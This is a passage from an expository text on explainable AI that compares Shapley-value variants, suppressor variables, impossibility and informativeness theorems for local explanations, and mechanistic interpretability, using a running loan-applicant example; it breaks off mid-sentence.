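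Intuitive concepts are informal, so nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures one. Bordt and colleagues describe two ways of arguing that a formula does. One is *convergence*, in which rival formalisations turn out to be equivalent. In the 1930s, for example, logicians defined computability in several ways that looked different, and then proved that they all define the same set of functions. The other is *derivation*, which starts from properties that any formalisation should have and proves that only one formula has them all. Cox's theorem of 1946 uses derivation to support the view that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability.

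Counterfactual explanations pass because people ask what would need to change to get a different result, and a counterfactual answers that question. Like any local explanation, it clearly covers only one case.

When a method reports only the *smallest* change, its answer can depend on the units. The refused applicant was one point short, so she needed 5,000 dollars more income, about 3,300 dollars less debt, or one more year in her job. With money in units of 10,000 dollars, these changes have sizes 0.5, 0.33 and 1, so the smallest is the change in debt. With money in thousands, the sizes are 5, 3.3 and 1, so the smallest is the extra year. All three changes are true answers to the general question, but to identify the smallest, someone must decide how many dollars count as much as a year.

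Bordt and colleagues argue that most feature attributions fail. Attributions are supposed to show which features were important to a prediction, but different methods give very different results for the same model and input, so they can't all be formalising the same concept.

That seems right, but it doesn't follow that each method lacks an interpretation. The mean and median of a set of incomes also differ, and both are useful because they answer different questions. Bordt and colleagues make a related point when they call it absurd to benchmark the mean against the median. So we have to examine attribution methods individually, and it makes sense to start with the one that has the best argument by derivation.

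### Shapley values for a postcode

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the payout of a cooperative game among its n players. Let v(S) be what a group of players S earns on its own. Player j then receives

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that doesn't include j, and |S| is the number of players in S. The last bracket is what j adds by joining S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which exactly the members of S arrive before j. So a player's Shapley value is what she adds on arrival, averaged over every order in which the players could arrive.

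*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) explains that this is the only division that satisfies four axioms. The shares add up to the whole payout, players who contribute equally receive equal shares, a player who never adds anything receives nothing, and a player's share in a combination of games is the same combination of that player's shares in the individual games.

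SHAP applies Shapley values to models by treating features as players. The payout to divide is the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output. For a group S of features, v(S) is the model's average output when those features keep the person's values and the remaining features vary. There is more than one way to vary the remaining features, and the choice can change the result.

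Suppose x1 is an applicant's postcode and x2 her group, each coded 0 or 1 with probability one half, and the two are always equal. The model is f = x1, so it ignores the group. The applicant's input is (1, 1), and her output is 1. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this case, without the labels, to compare two ways of averaging:

| Features held at 1 | Average output if the other feature varies separately | Average output among people who share the held value |
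|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 |
| Group | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only in the row for the group. If the postcode varies separately, holding the group at 1 doesn't affect the postcode, so the average output stays at 0.5. But everyone whose group is 1 also has postcode 1, so among those people the output is always 1.

With two features there are two orders of arrival, and each counts for half. Averaging separately gives

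- postcode: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5
- group: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

Conditioning on the correlation gives

- postcode: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25
- group: ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the gap between her output and the average.

The axioms allow the 0.25 for group even though the model ignores that feature. Janzing and colleagues explain that the axiom about players who add nothing applies to the game v, not the model f. Under conditioning, group does add something to the game, because learning it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The derivation therefore determines how to divide the payout only after someone has chosen the game. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says this choice is often the most consequential in the method, and counts four distinct versions in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*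 (2019) alone.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues think separate averaging is correct. Like Buijsman, they treat a program's inputs as the causes of its output, so they measure a feature's influence by setting that input and leaving the others alone. Financial risk researchers have argued for conditioning instead, because separate averaging runs the model on people who can't exist, such as an applicant with postcode 1 and group 0.

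The disagreement is clearer with two more models, g = x2 and h = x1 × x2, alongside f = x1. Since the features are always equal, all three models give the same output for any real applicant. Conditioning gives each model attributions of 0.25 and 0.25. Separate averaging gives 0.5 and 0 for f, 0 and 0.5 for g, and 0.25 and 0.25 for h. It distinguishes the models only because it evaluates them on impossible applicants. This helps someone who wants to know which formula the lender uses, but is irrelevant to someone who cares only how the lender's decisions vary across the population.

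Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, conclude that neither method is right in general. They tried both on a model that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and reset them one at a time to the average, to see how fast the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the ranking from separate averaging. That was almost bound to happen, because in a linear model a feature's Shapley value under separate averaging is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much resetting the feature changes the score.

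For their other test, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then fitted a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated cluster and leave out the rest. Conditioning recovered more of the 40 genes because it gave some credit to genes the model had left out. But separate averaging did about as well when they used a model that spreads its weight across correlated genes, and it took seconds instead of six hours, so a scientist who wants to learn about genes can change the model as well as the explanation.

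In a model of mortality, conditioning also gave credit to body mass index, which was not among the model's inputs. As a description of the calculation, this is false. (It may still help to reveal a model that relies indirectly on an attribute its designers left out.)

Shapley values can have an interpretation in Bordt and colleagues' sense if whoever reports them specifies which game they come from. Under separate averaging, a Shapley value measures how much setting an input changes the output. Under conditioning, it measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output. The applicant can't tell from a chart labelled "feature importance" which of these it shows.

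### A feature that cancels noise

Suppose the owner of a weighbridge knows what each truck weighs loaded and empty, and wants to know the weight of the cargo. The best model subtracts the empty weight from the loaded weight. If drivers load heavy and light trucks alike, the empty weight is unrelated to the cargo weight, but it is still necessary for the calculation.

In symbols, x1 = y + n and x2 = n, where y is the target and n is noise, and the best model is x1 − x2. Statisticians call x2 a *suppressor*, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses a version in which y is 1 or −1, and derives what common methods report when the noise in the two features is correlated. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients (which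 adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline input) and counterfactual explanations all give the suppressor a role. The best model's weight on the suppressor can be more than twice its weight on the informative feature. A few methods that account for correlations in the data give the suppressor exactly zero importance.

To see how far the answers can differ, suppose n is equally likely to be any whole number from −5 to 5, and the input is x1 = 4 and x2 = 3, so the output is 1.

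| Question about x2 | Answer |
|---|---|
| How far does setting x2 to 3 move the output? (Shapley value, separate averaging) | −3 |
| How much does learning that x2 is 3 change the expected output? (Shapley value, conditioning) | +0.5 |
| What change in x2 alone would turn the output into −1? (Counterfactual) | From 3 to 5 |
| Does x2 on its own help to predict y? (Statistical association) | No |

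The +0.5 arises because x1 = 4 fits both y = 1 with n = 3 and y = −1 with n = 5, so determining y requires x2 as well as x1.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that for most of the purposes people have in mind, only the last question matters. They propose the *statistical association property* as a test of correctness. A method has the property if it gives a feature importance only when that feature is statistically associated with the target:

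x_j is important ⇒ x_j and y are not independent.

They regard this as necessary but not sufficient for using attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries, or find out what to change in the world.

*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example of how ordinary Shapley values can mislead. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In the paper's simplified formula, his glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate he ate, plus 40 if he has diabetes, plus some noise. After 60 grams, the expected reading is 109 without diabetes and 149 with it, so a reading of 149 strongly suggests the disease. After 110 grams, the expected readings are 129 and 169, and 149 is halfway between them. For a given reading, eating more carbohydrate is therefore evidence against diabetes, and ordinary Shapley values show carbohydrate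 with a negative effect. A reader could easily conclude that a large breakfast protects people from diabetes.

The obvious objection is that the model does use x2, the empty weight. Without it, the weighbridge formula would give the wrong answer for nearly every truck, so an account that gives x2 no role is false. Haufe and colleagues concede that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features those are. But they question what "using a feature" means here. The model's output equals y, so it has no correlation with the empty weight across all trucks.

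Both sides describe the same formula correctly. If a clerk types in a higher empty weight and changes nothing else, the output falls. If the owner moves the same cargo to a heavier truck, both weights rise and the output stays the same. The applicant's new job raised the same issue, since editing one entry on a form differs from changing what it records.

The proposed test also has a limitation that Martin and Haufe acknowledge. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, each is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and y = x1 × x2. Neither feature alone is associated with y, so a method with the statistical association property can't assign importance to either, even though together they determine y. Martin and Haufe propose a version of the Shapley value that accounts for features in combination, but uses what would happen if someone *set* the other features instead of observing them. In the diabetes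 example, it gives carbohydrate no importance. It requires knowledge of what causes what, which generally can't be learned from data alone.

The statistical association property is therefore too strict as a general definition of a correct explanation. It is reasonable as a rule about what one may infer, because many people who read that a feature is "important" will assume it is related to the outcome. Even a developer who knows that the model uses a feature may not know what to do about it. According to *Feature salience* (2026), if an image model uses a watermark only to cancel noise, "correcting" the model is unnecessary and could make it less accurate. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that the effect of such suppressors on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

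Suppressors also complicate Rudin's advice to use interpretable models. Anyone can follow the calculation x1 − x2, but the formula alone doesn't show whether x2 is subtracted because it is negatively associated with y or because it cancels noise in x1.

### What attributions can't guarantee

An applicant who sees that income has a positive attribution will probably assume that a higher income would raise her score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large class of methods and models, this inference can be no better than a guess.

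The theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions for an input add up to the model's output for that input minus the model's average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is *linear* if, for any model that sums separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

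A model with income as its only feature shows how the proof works. Suppose the applicant earns 40,000 dollars, and everyone in the baseline earns either 20,000 or 80,000. Two models both give her a score of 4 and everyone in the baseline a score of 3. Because income is the only feature, completeness fixes its attribution at 4 − 3 = 1 in both models, even though just above and below 40,000 dollars the score could rise with income in one model and fall in the other.

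Bilodeau and colleagues prove that one can always find such pairs, for any local behaviour and any attribution, under two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes she is asking about.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size generally meet this condition.

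They state the result in terms of a test. Suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. Let *specificity* be her chance of correctly accepting that it rises, and *sensitivity* her chance of correctly detecting that it falls, each for the least favourable model in the class. Then

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A person who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1, so the attribution guarantees her nothing.

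The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, such as the lender's three-weight formula, for which most methods recover the right answer. It also doesn't cover the model's slope at the applicant's exact input, which is reliable for small enough changes. And because the theorem concerns the worst case, it doesn't settle whether attributions work for the networks that people actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Simpler local methods, including slopes and LIME, sometimes did much better on tables, but not on images.

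In a study of clinical trials that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result, but a value near zero doesn't imply this in general.

Rerunning the model on changed inputs is more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether changing any of ten features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. This check never raises a false alarm and detects over 90% of real effects, provided the output can't change too steeply. An applicant who receives only a chart can't rerun the model.

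The result counts against using SHAP to answer what-if questions, but Shapley values can still be informative. In the income example, the attribution of 1 correctly measures how far the applicant scored above the average. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) similarly warns against these methods, though for different reasons, except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Bordt and colleagues would add that some questions, such as whether to trust a model, are too broad for any single statistic to answer. They also expect statistics like SHAP to be useful mainly to experts, except for counterfactuals, which they think people can use without training.

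### Three criteria from Murdoch and colleagues

In *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), Murdoch, Singh and colleagues propose three criteria for choosing an interpretation method. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. *Descriptive accuracy* is how well the interpretation captures the relationships the model has learned. An interpretation has *relevancy* if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about.

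Descriptive accuracy is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call faithfulness, and relevancy resembles the audience and purpose in Merry and colleagues' definition. Predictive accuracy, unlike the other two, concerns the model and not the explanation. Murdoch and colleagues include it because they want to learn about the world through the model, and they would learn little from a model that fits the data badly, however well they described it. For the same reason, they don't trust an interpretation if training on slightly less data would change the model greatly.

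A refused applicant has a different aim. Even if the lender's model predicts defaults no better than chance, something still led it to refuse her, and she can demand to know what. The explanation that a classifier labeled a husky a wolf because of the snow is good because it exposes a bad model. An explanation of a model's output therefore doesn't require the model to predict accurately, though an explanation of the world does. Murdoch and colleagues partly allow for this when they say that descriptive accuracy can matter more in an audit.

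They also describe the trade-off between simple models and accurate ones. The weighbridge model doesn't face this trade-off, because it predicts the cargo perfectly and its weights, 1 and −1, describe the model perfectly. But someone who reads those weights could still conclude that heavier trucks carry less cargo. Of the three criteria, only relevancy could rule out that mistake, but its requirement of "insight" is too vague to do so. Bordt and colleagues' condition is more precise because it requires the model's owner to specify which question the weights answer.

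But a statistic can have a clear interpretation and still be useless to the person who receives it. The lender's error rate is easy to interpret, but it doesn't explain to an applicant why she was refused, so relevancy has to remain a separate requirement. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), which builds on the three criteria, makes relevancy more demanding for people who want to contest a decision. It argues that an accurate description is irrelevant to them if it leaves out the values on which the system rests. The applicant may learn that each 10,000 dollars of debt lowers her score by three points, but to challenge the rule itself she would also need to know why the lender thinks that penalty is justified.

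## What an explanation allows its recipient to rule out

If an applicant asks why she scored 4 and the lender replies that the model gave her 4 points, the reply is true of the model but useless to her, because she already knew her score. A definition that required only truth or faithfulness would have to accept this reply as an explanation.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, propose a definition that excludes it. They later revised the paper under the more cautious title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

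### Crossing models off a list

Under the definition, an explanation is evidence about which model the lender is using. Suppose the applicant knows that the model is one of three formulas, with income and debt measured in units of $10,000.

| Possible model | Her score | Her score with 10,000 dollars more income |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × income − 3 × debt + tenure | 4 | 6 |
| income − debt + tenure | 4 | 5 |
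| 2 × income − 2 × debt + tenure | 6 | 8 |

Her score of 4 rules out the third formula. If the lender adds that each $10,000 of debt lowers the score by three points, she can rule out the second too, and she knows what any other applicant would score.

In general, let F be the class of models that the recipient considers possible, f the actual model, x₀ the input and E(f, x₀) the explanation. She narrows the class twice:

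F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

F_explain = {g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

The first set contains the models that match the output, and the second contains those that also match the explanation. (Some methods allow several correct explanations of one output. F_explain then contains every model for which the given explanation would be correct.)

An explanation is *non-trivial* if F_explain is smaller than F_predict, which means that it rules out at least one model. It is *informative* if it also narrows the predictions that are possible for other inputs. To check this, draw n inputs x₁, …, xₙ at random from the population. The explanation is informative if, for some n, the following has a probability above zero:

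some g in F_predict gives outputs g(x₁), …, g(xₙ) that no single h in F_explain reproduces.

Repeating the output is trivial because it rules out no model in F_predict. Telling the applicant that income is the largest number on her form is also trivial, because that depends only on the form and would be true whatever model the lender used. A reason that the lender invents without looking at the model is likewise trivial for ruling out models.

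Some explanations are non-trivial but still uninformative. A decision tree's output changes only at its thresholds, so its slope is zero everywhere else. An applicant who earns 40,000 dollars and learns that the slope at her income is zero can rule out trees with a threshold at exactly 40,000 dollars. But she can't rule out otherwise identical trees with that threshold a fraction of a cent lower, which give the same output for everyone in a random sample (if incomes can take any value). The explanation therefore doesn't help her predict anything new, even though it rules out infinitely many models.

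The 2025 version compared the two sets by their *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the models in a class can fit random labels. A drop in this complexity still implies that an explanation is informative. But for some classes, such as trees whose outputs have no upper limit, the complexity is infinite both before and after the explanation, so it can't drop.

### How a ripple hides a slope

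One common kind of explanation is the *gradient*, the slope of the model's output at the input in question. LIME's explanations approximate it.

At x = 1, the single-input model f(x) = 2x + 1 has an output of 3 and a gradient of 2. If the recipient knows that the model is a straight line, these two numbers determine it, because only one line passes through the point (1, 3) with slope 2.

Now suppose the model might also have tiny ripples. Adding 0.01 sin(1000(x − 1)) leaves the output at x = 1 unchanged and changes no other prediction by more than 0.01, which makes no practical difference. But it raises the gradient at x = 1 from 2 to 2 + 0.01 × 1000 = 12.

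Very different models can also have the same gradient at a point. The line 5x − 2 gives 3 at x = 1, as the original model does, but its gradient is 5. Subtracting a small ripple, 0.01 sin(300(x − 1)), lowers the gradient at x = 1 to 2 and leaves the output there unchanged. The rippled line then matches the original in both output and gradient at x = 1, although at x = 2 the original gives 5 and the rippled line gives about 8. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative on the class of straight lines with ripples, however small the ripples are required to be.

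### Gradients, Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals

The same happens if the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning that it has a slope everywhere. The proof is short:

1. Draw any number of inputs at random. With probability 1, none of them is exactly x₀, so some small ball around x₀ contains none of them.
2. Take any model g that gives the right output at x₀, whatever its gradient there.
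3. Build a new model that copies f very close to x₀, copies g outside the ball, and passes smoothly from one to the other in between.
4. The new model has the same output and gradient as f at x₀, so the explanation can't rule it out. It also agrees with g on every sampled input.

The explanation therefore rules out no set of predictions. It would rule some out if there were also a limit on how fast the model's slope can change. A limit on steepness alone isn't enough, because a ripple can still change the slope at one point. In the first example, the ripple takes the slope from 12 to −8 within about 0.003 of x = 1. If the slope could change by at most 2 per unit of x, a model with output 3 and gradient 2 at x = 1 would have to output between 3.19 and 3.21 at x = 1.1.

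The table gives the main theorems, including those for *anchors*. An anchor is a rule that covers the applicant, such as "debt over 15,000 dollars", together with the rule's *precision*. Precision is the share of covered applications that get the same decision as hers.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even one of limited steepness; any polynomial | A straight line; a function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes; a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
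| Shapley values with separate averaging | A decision tree of any depth; a sum of such trees, one per feature | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | (no such result) | A decision tree of any depth |
| Any one counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function | A decision tree of limited depth; a function of limited steepness |
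| The closest counterfactual | (no such result) | A decision tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function |

The result for Shapley values is the most surprising, since they depend on the model's behaviour far from the applicant. But that behaviour affects them only through the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with her. If features vary continuously, a random sample almost surely contains no such people. A deep enough tree can have a tiny leaf for each sampled person, with any output, and offset the effect on the average with different outputs in some other region.

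The same is true even of additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature. In these models, the Shapley value for debt is exactly what her debt contributes minus what debt contributes on average. She learns how the model treats her own debt, but not how it would treat any other amount.

Collecting explanations from many applicants doesn't generally help, because the negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations. Overlapping anchors are an exception. Suppose the lender refuses 90% of applicants who owe more than 10,000 dollars. A fifth of that group owes 12,000 dollars or less, and the lender refuses half of those. The approved half is 10% of the whole group, which accounts for every approval. The two imperfect anchors therefore imply a perfect one, that the lender refuses everyone who owes more than 12,000 dollars.

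### Must the model already be simple?

Günther and colleagues set out to support an informal conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every input "already has to be simple". Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, heard one of them, Ulrike von Luxburg, present an early form of the argument in December 2023. In Hullman's account, the available guarantees cover simple settings, where people hardly need explanations, but offer little for the deep networks that people do need explained. She compares this with older work on clustering, where proofs that an algorithm would find the right groups assumed the groups were distinct enough for anyone to see in the data.

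The theorems support a weaker claim than the conjecture. They concern what the recipient knows about the model, not how simple the model is. The line 2x + 1 is very simple, but its gradient is uninformative to a recipient who can't rule out ripples. She needs the lender's assurance that the model is a straight line as much as she needs the gradient.

Simplicity isn't sufficient either, since gradients are uninformative even on trees only three questions deep. And "limited depth" can be a very generous limit. Shapley values are informative on the class of trees up to 40 questions deep, which can have about a trillion leaves. (The proof uses samples of at least that many inputs, so the information may be far too slight for anyone to notice.)

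Perfect anchors and closest counterfactuals are the clearest exceptions. They are informative however complicated the model is, because each is a claim about a whole region. If the closest approved application is a certain distance from hers, the model rejects every application nearer than that. But such claims are hard to establish, and the usual search methods return a nearby approved application without showing that it is the closest. Günther and colleagues find that even the smallest change to a single feature is uninformative on the rich classes, since it leaves open what happens when several features change together.

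So local explanations of a complicated model can be informative if something extends them beyond the single input they explain. The most popular methods don't do this themselves.

### Possible and probable

A recipient can learn a good deal from an explanation that counts as uninformative. If an applicant scored 4 and her Shapley values add up to −1, she can work out that the model's average score is 5. For deep trees, the explanation still counts as uninformative, because some tree with that average fits any set of outputs on a finite sample.

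The result that anchors are uninformative on deep trees is harder to accept. Suppose the lender truthfully says that its model refuses 95% of applicants who owe more than $15,000. If 20 such applicants arrive at random, the probability that the model approves them all is 0.05²⁰, less than one in 10²⁶. The anchor is still uninformative because, for any 20 such applicants, some deep tree approves all of them and refuses 95% of all applicants who owe that much.

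The definition thus allows someone to choose the model after seeing the sample. This is a reasonable precaution against a lender who knows which cases a regulator will check and can design the model around them, but it is too pessimistic if the lender fixed the model before the applicants arrived. Günther and colleagues leave reasoning about what is probable, rather than possible, to future work.

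Some methods are unreliable even when judged on average rather than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues, whose impossibility theorem is also a worst-case result, prove an average-case one for the simple models axⁿ − x, where n is fixed and a is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean zero. They check whether the attribution at x = 1 has the same sign as the slope there. For SHAP, integrated gradients and similar methods, with suitable baselines, the sign is wrong more than a quarter of the time. For example, x² − x is rising at x = 1, where its output is 0. If the baseline inputs average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the average output is 0.75, so the attribution is −0.75, which has the wrong sign.

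The definition also undervalues counterfactuals. If the lender tells the applicant she would get the loan with $10,000 less debt, and she plans to pay off exactly that much, the statement tells her what she needs to know. Under the definition, it is uninformative for continuous functions only because a random sample will almost never contain that exact application.

Figures on real forms are often rounded, so exact matches do occur. With the lookup table of 800,000 possible applications, the counterfactual reveals one row besides her own. That halves the number of possible tables, and a random sample might include the row, so the counterfactual is informative. But it reveals nothing about the other 799,998 rows. The definition classifies explanations only as informative or not, so it can't distinguish this one from an explanation that settles most of the table.

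All the theorems concern models that take a table of numerical features, not images or text, and the negative ones generally assume that those features vary continuously. Günther and colleagues point to a pattern in image classification that fits their results, though they haven't proved a theorem for that case. Gradients often look like noise for ordinary classifiers, but make more sense to people when the classifier is robust to small changes in the image.

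### What the recipient already knows

Whether an explanation is informative depends on F, and therefore on the recipient's background knowledge. A gradient is informative to someone who knows that the model is a polynomial whose degree and coefficients are limited, but not to someone who knows only that it is a polynomial. It is trivial to someone who already knows the slope. Informativeness is relative to a person, like opacity in Humphreys's sense. A lender that calls an explanation "informative" should therefore specify what it assumes the recipient knows.

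If an engineer has the network's file, F contains only the actual model, so under this definition every explanation is trivial to her. But engineers with full access to a network are among the people who most want it explained. In effect, the definition assumes that the recipient has already worked out everything that follows from what she knows.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* reaches a similar result about decisions. Suppose a loan officer has an applicant's form and score, and knows exactly how likely people with each combination of figures are to repay. An explanation computed from the form and the score can't improve her decisions, because it contains nothing about repayment that she couldn't already infer. If explanations help real loan officers, it is because those officers don't infer everything they could from the form.

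One of the two results assumes a loan officer who knows everything about borrowers, and the other assumes an engineer who knows everything about the model. An explanation can still help a real loan officer or engineer by doing work she couldn't do herself, but neither framework counts this help as new information. Informativeness is therefore a better test of explanations for applicants and outside auditors, who don't have the model, than for the people who built it.

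Informativeness doesn't guarantee truth. A method that always reported the gradient with the wrong sign would be as informative as one that reported it correctly, because a recipient who knew the method could reverse the sign. Günther and colleagues call informativeness stronger than faithfulness, and it does exclude faithful but empty statements. But a recipient who didn't know the sign was reversed would draw the wrong conclusion, so a definition also needs a truth condition.

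### Adding facts about stability

Günther and colleagues doubt that current local methods can satisfy the AI Act's right to an explanation unless the developer adds further facts. Their main proposal is to report the explanation together with a region in which it is *locally stable*. For a gradient, the lender would state a radius r and a rate δ such that, for any two inputs x and y within r of the applicant's,

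‖gradient at x − gradient at y‖ ≤ δ × ‖x − y‖.

They prove that this makes gradients informative on the class of functions of limited steepness, where a gradient alone is not. In the straight-line example, suppose the lender reports a gradient of 2 at x = 1, with r = 0.5 and δ = 2. The recipient can work out that the output at x = 1.5 lies between 3.75 and 4.25, but she still knows almost nothing about the output at x = 2.

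The stable region may be tiny for many networks. Bilodeau and colleagues note that networks built from ReLUs, a very common type of unit, consist of straight-line pieces. The gradient can jump where two pieces meet, and no finite δ allows a jump, so the guarantee can't extend past the first one.

The recipient also has to trust the guarantee. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* describes a local explanation as a region plus a simple rule, which is trustworthy only if the rule approximates the model throughout the region. Past decisions probably include too few cases from the region to check this. With ten features, a region that spans a tenth of each feature's range contains only one in ten billion applications, if applications are spread evenly. A regulator who can rerun the model can choose test cases inside the region, but no finite number of reruns can rule out that the model departs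 from the rule somewhere between them.

A lender could instead build the limit into the model. Günther and colleagues cite research on networks trained so that their output can't change faster than a set rate. This would make a counterfactual informative, but not a gradient, since the output could still have small ripples. Suppose the refused applicant learns that with 10,000 dollars less debt she would score 7, two points above the cutoff. If the score can change by at most four points per 10,000 dollars of debt, she would also get the loan with any debt within 5,000 dollars of that reduced amount. If the limit is 2,000 points per 10,000 dollars, she can be sure of the loan only within 10 dollars of it.

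## Testing explanations of a network's internal working

Gradients, anchors and counterfactuals all describe a model by its outputs for various inputs. *Mechanistic interpretability* instead explains what a network does in terms of its internal parts and how they work together.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Suppose two networks score applicants as 2 × income − 3 × debt + tenure. The first multiplies each figure by its weight and adds the results. The second calculates income minus debt, doubles it, subtracts the debt once more and adds the tenure. For the refused applicant, the second gives 2 × (4 − 2) − 2 + 2 = 4, the same as the first. The two networks give every applicant the same score, so they have the same Shapley values and the same counterfactuals. But only the second has a part that holds the applicant's income minus her debt, and a mechanistic explanation would include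 that part.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, the numbers the neurons produce. An explanation of the first network would be behaviourally faithful to the second, but not explanatorily faithful.

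*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in the field don't yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Philosophers have made some proposals. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Kästner and Crook borrow the idea of a mechanism from the life sciences. They want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by uncovering its *functional organisation*, meaning the organised activities of the parts that matter to its behaviour. Those parts may be single neurons or groups of neurons that nobody designed as a unit.

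Their main example is a study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, by Chris Olah and colleagues. It found a group of neurons, with about 50,000 parameters across five layers, that detects curves:

1. The researchers generated the image that most excited each neuron, and sorted the neurons into families, such as those for lines and those for curves.
2. They followed the connections backwards from the curve detectors. Simple edge filters feed detectors for lines and rough curves, which in turn feed the curve detectors.
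3. They considered a rival hypothesis, that the neurons recognise particular curved objects. Artificial curves in different colours and fills excited the neurons just as well, which counts against it.
4. One of them built a curve detector with the same structure by setting the weights by hand. It responded to images much as the original did.

Kästner and Crook regard the last step as a severe test, because a wrong account would probably have produced a detector that behaved differently.

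A list of important inputs may not be enough to explain a model's output. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, labelled an apple a phone if someone stuck a note saying "phone" on it. A feature attribution could show that the note affected the label, but not why it outweighed the apple. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

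*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a stricter definition, with four criteria. An explanation must be:

- *model-level*, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not a larger system that includes, for example, web search or written reasoning;
- *ontic*, meaning that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions;
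- *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it follows the causes step by step from input to output without gaps;
- *falsifiable*, meaning that some test could show it to be wrong.

The first criterion excludes a language model's chain of thought, though the paper attributes this to the history of the field rather than to any deeper reason. The second excludes the idealised surrogates that Fleisher defends, however much they help people. Kästner and Crook ask for more in one respect, because they want an account of how the whole trained network works, while the four criteria can apply to an explanation of a single behaviour.

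### A dead salmon and a random network

A falsifiable explanation earns some trust only by passing a test that a false one would probably fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, revised November 2026), a position paper by Méloux and colleagues, argues that many tests in use are too easy to meet this standard.

The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional situations. A scan covers many spots, and the researchers tested each one separately without applying the standard statistical corrections for running many tests. If someone runs 1,000 tests on pure noise and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising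 by chance, about 50 will look like discoveries.

Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a version of BERT, an older language model, that had random weights and so had learned nothing. In each layer, they looked for patterns of activity correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, and found some that passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. They deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and they expect that these weak correlations would not survive the correction.

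They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations. It predicted the sentiment of the reviews better than chance, probably because even a random network turns different words into different numbers. A review containing "awful" produces different activations from one containing "superb", and the probe can learn which activations go with which label.

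The comparison with the salmon is not exact, because the random network's activations do contain information about the reviews, while the salmon's brain contained none about the photographs. The probe correctly detects that information, but this does not show that the network works out whether a review is positive, because the probe itself does the classifying.

### Comparison with randomised networks

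Suppose an engineer claims that a certain group of neurons in the lender's network calculates the ratio of debt to income. The remedy in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would have her do the following:

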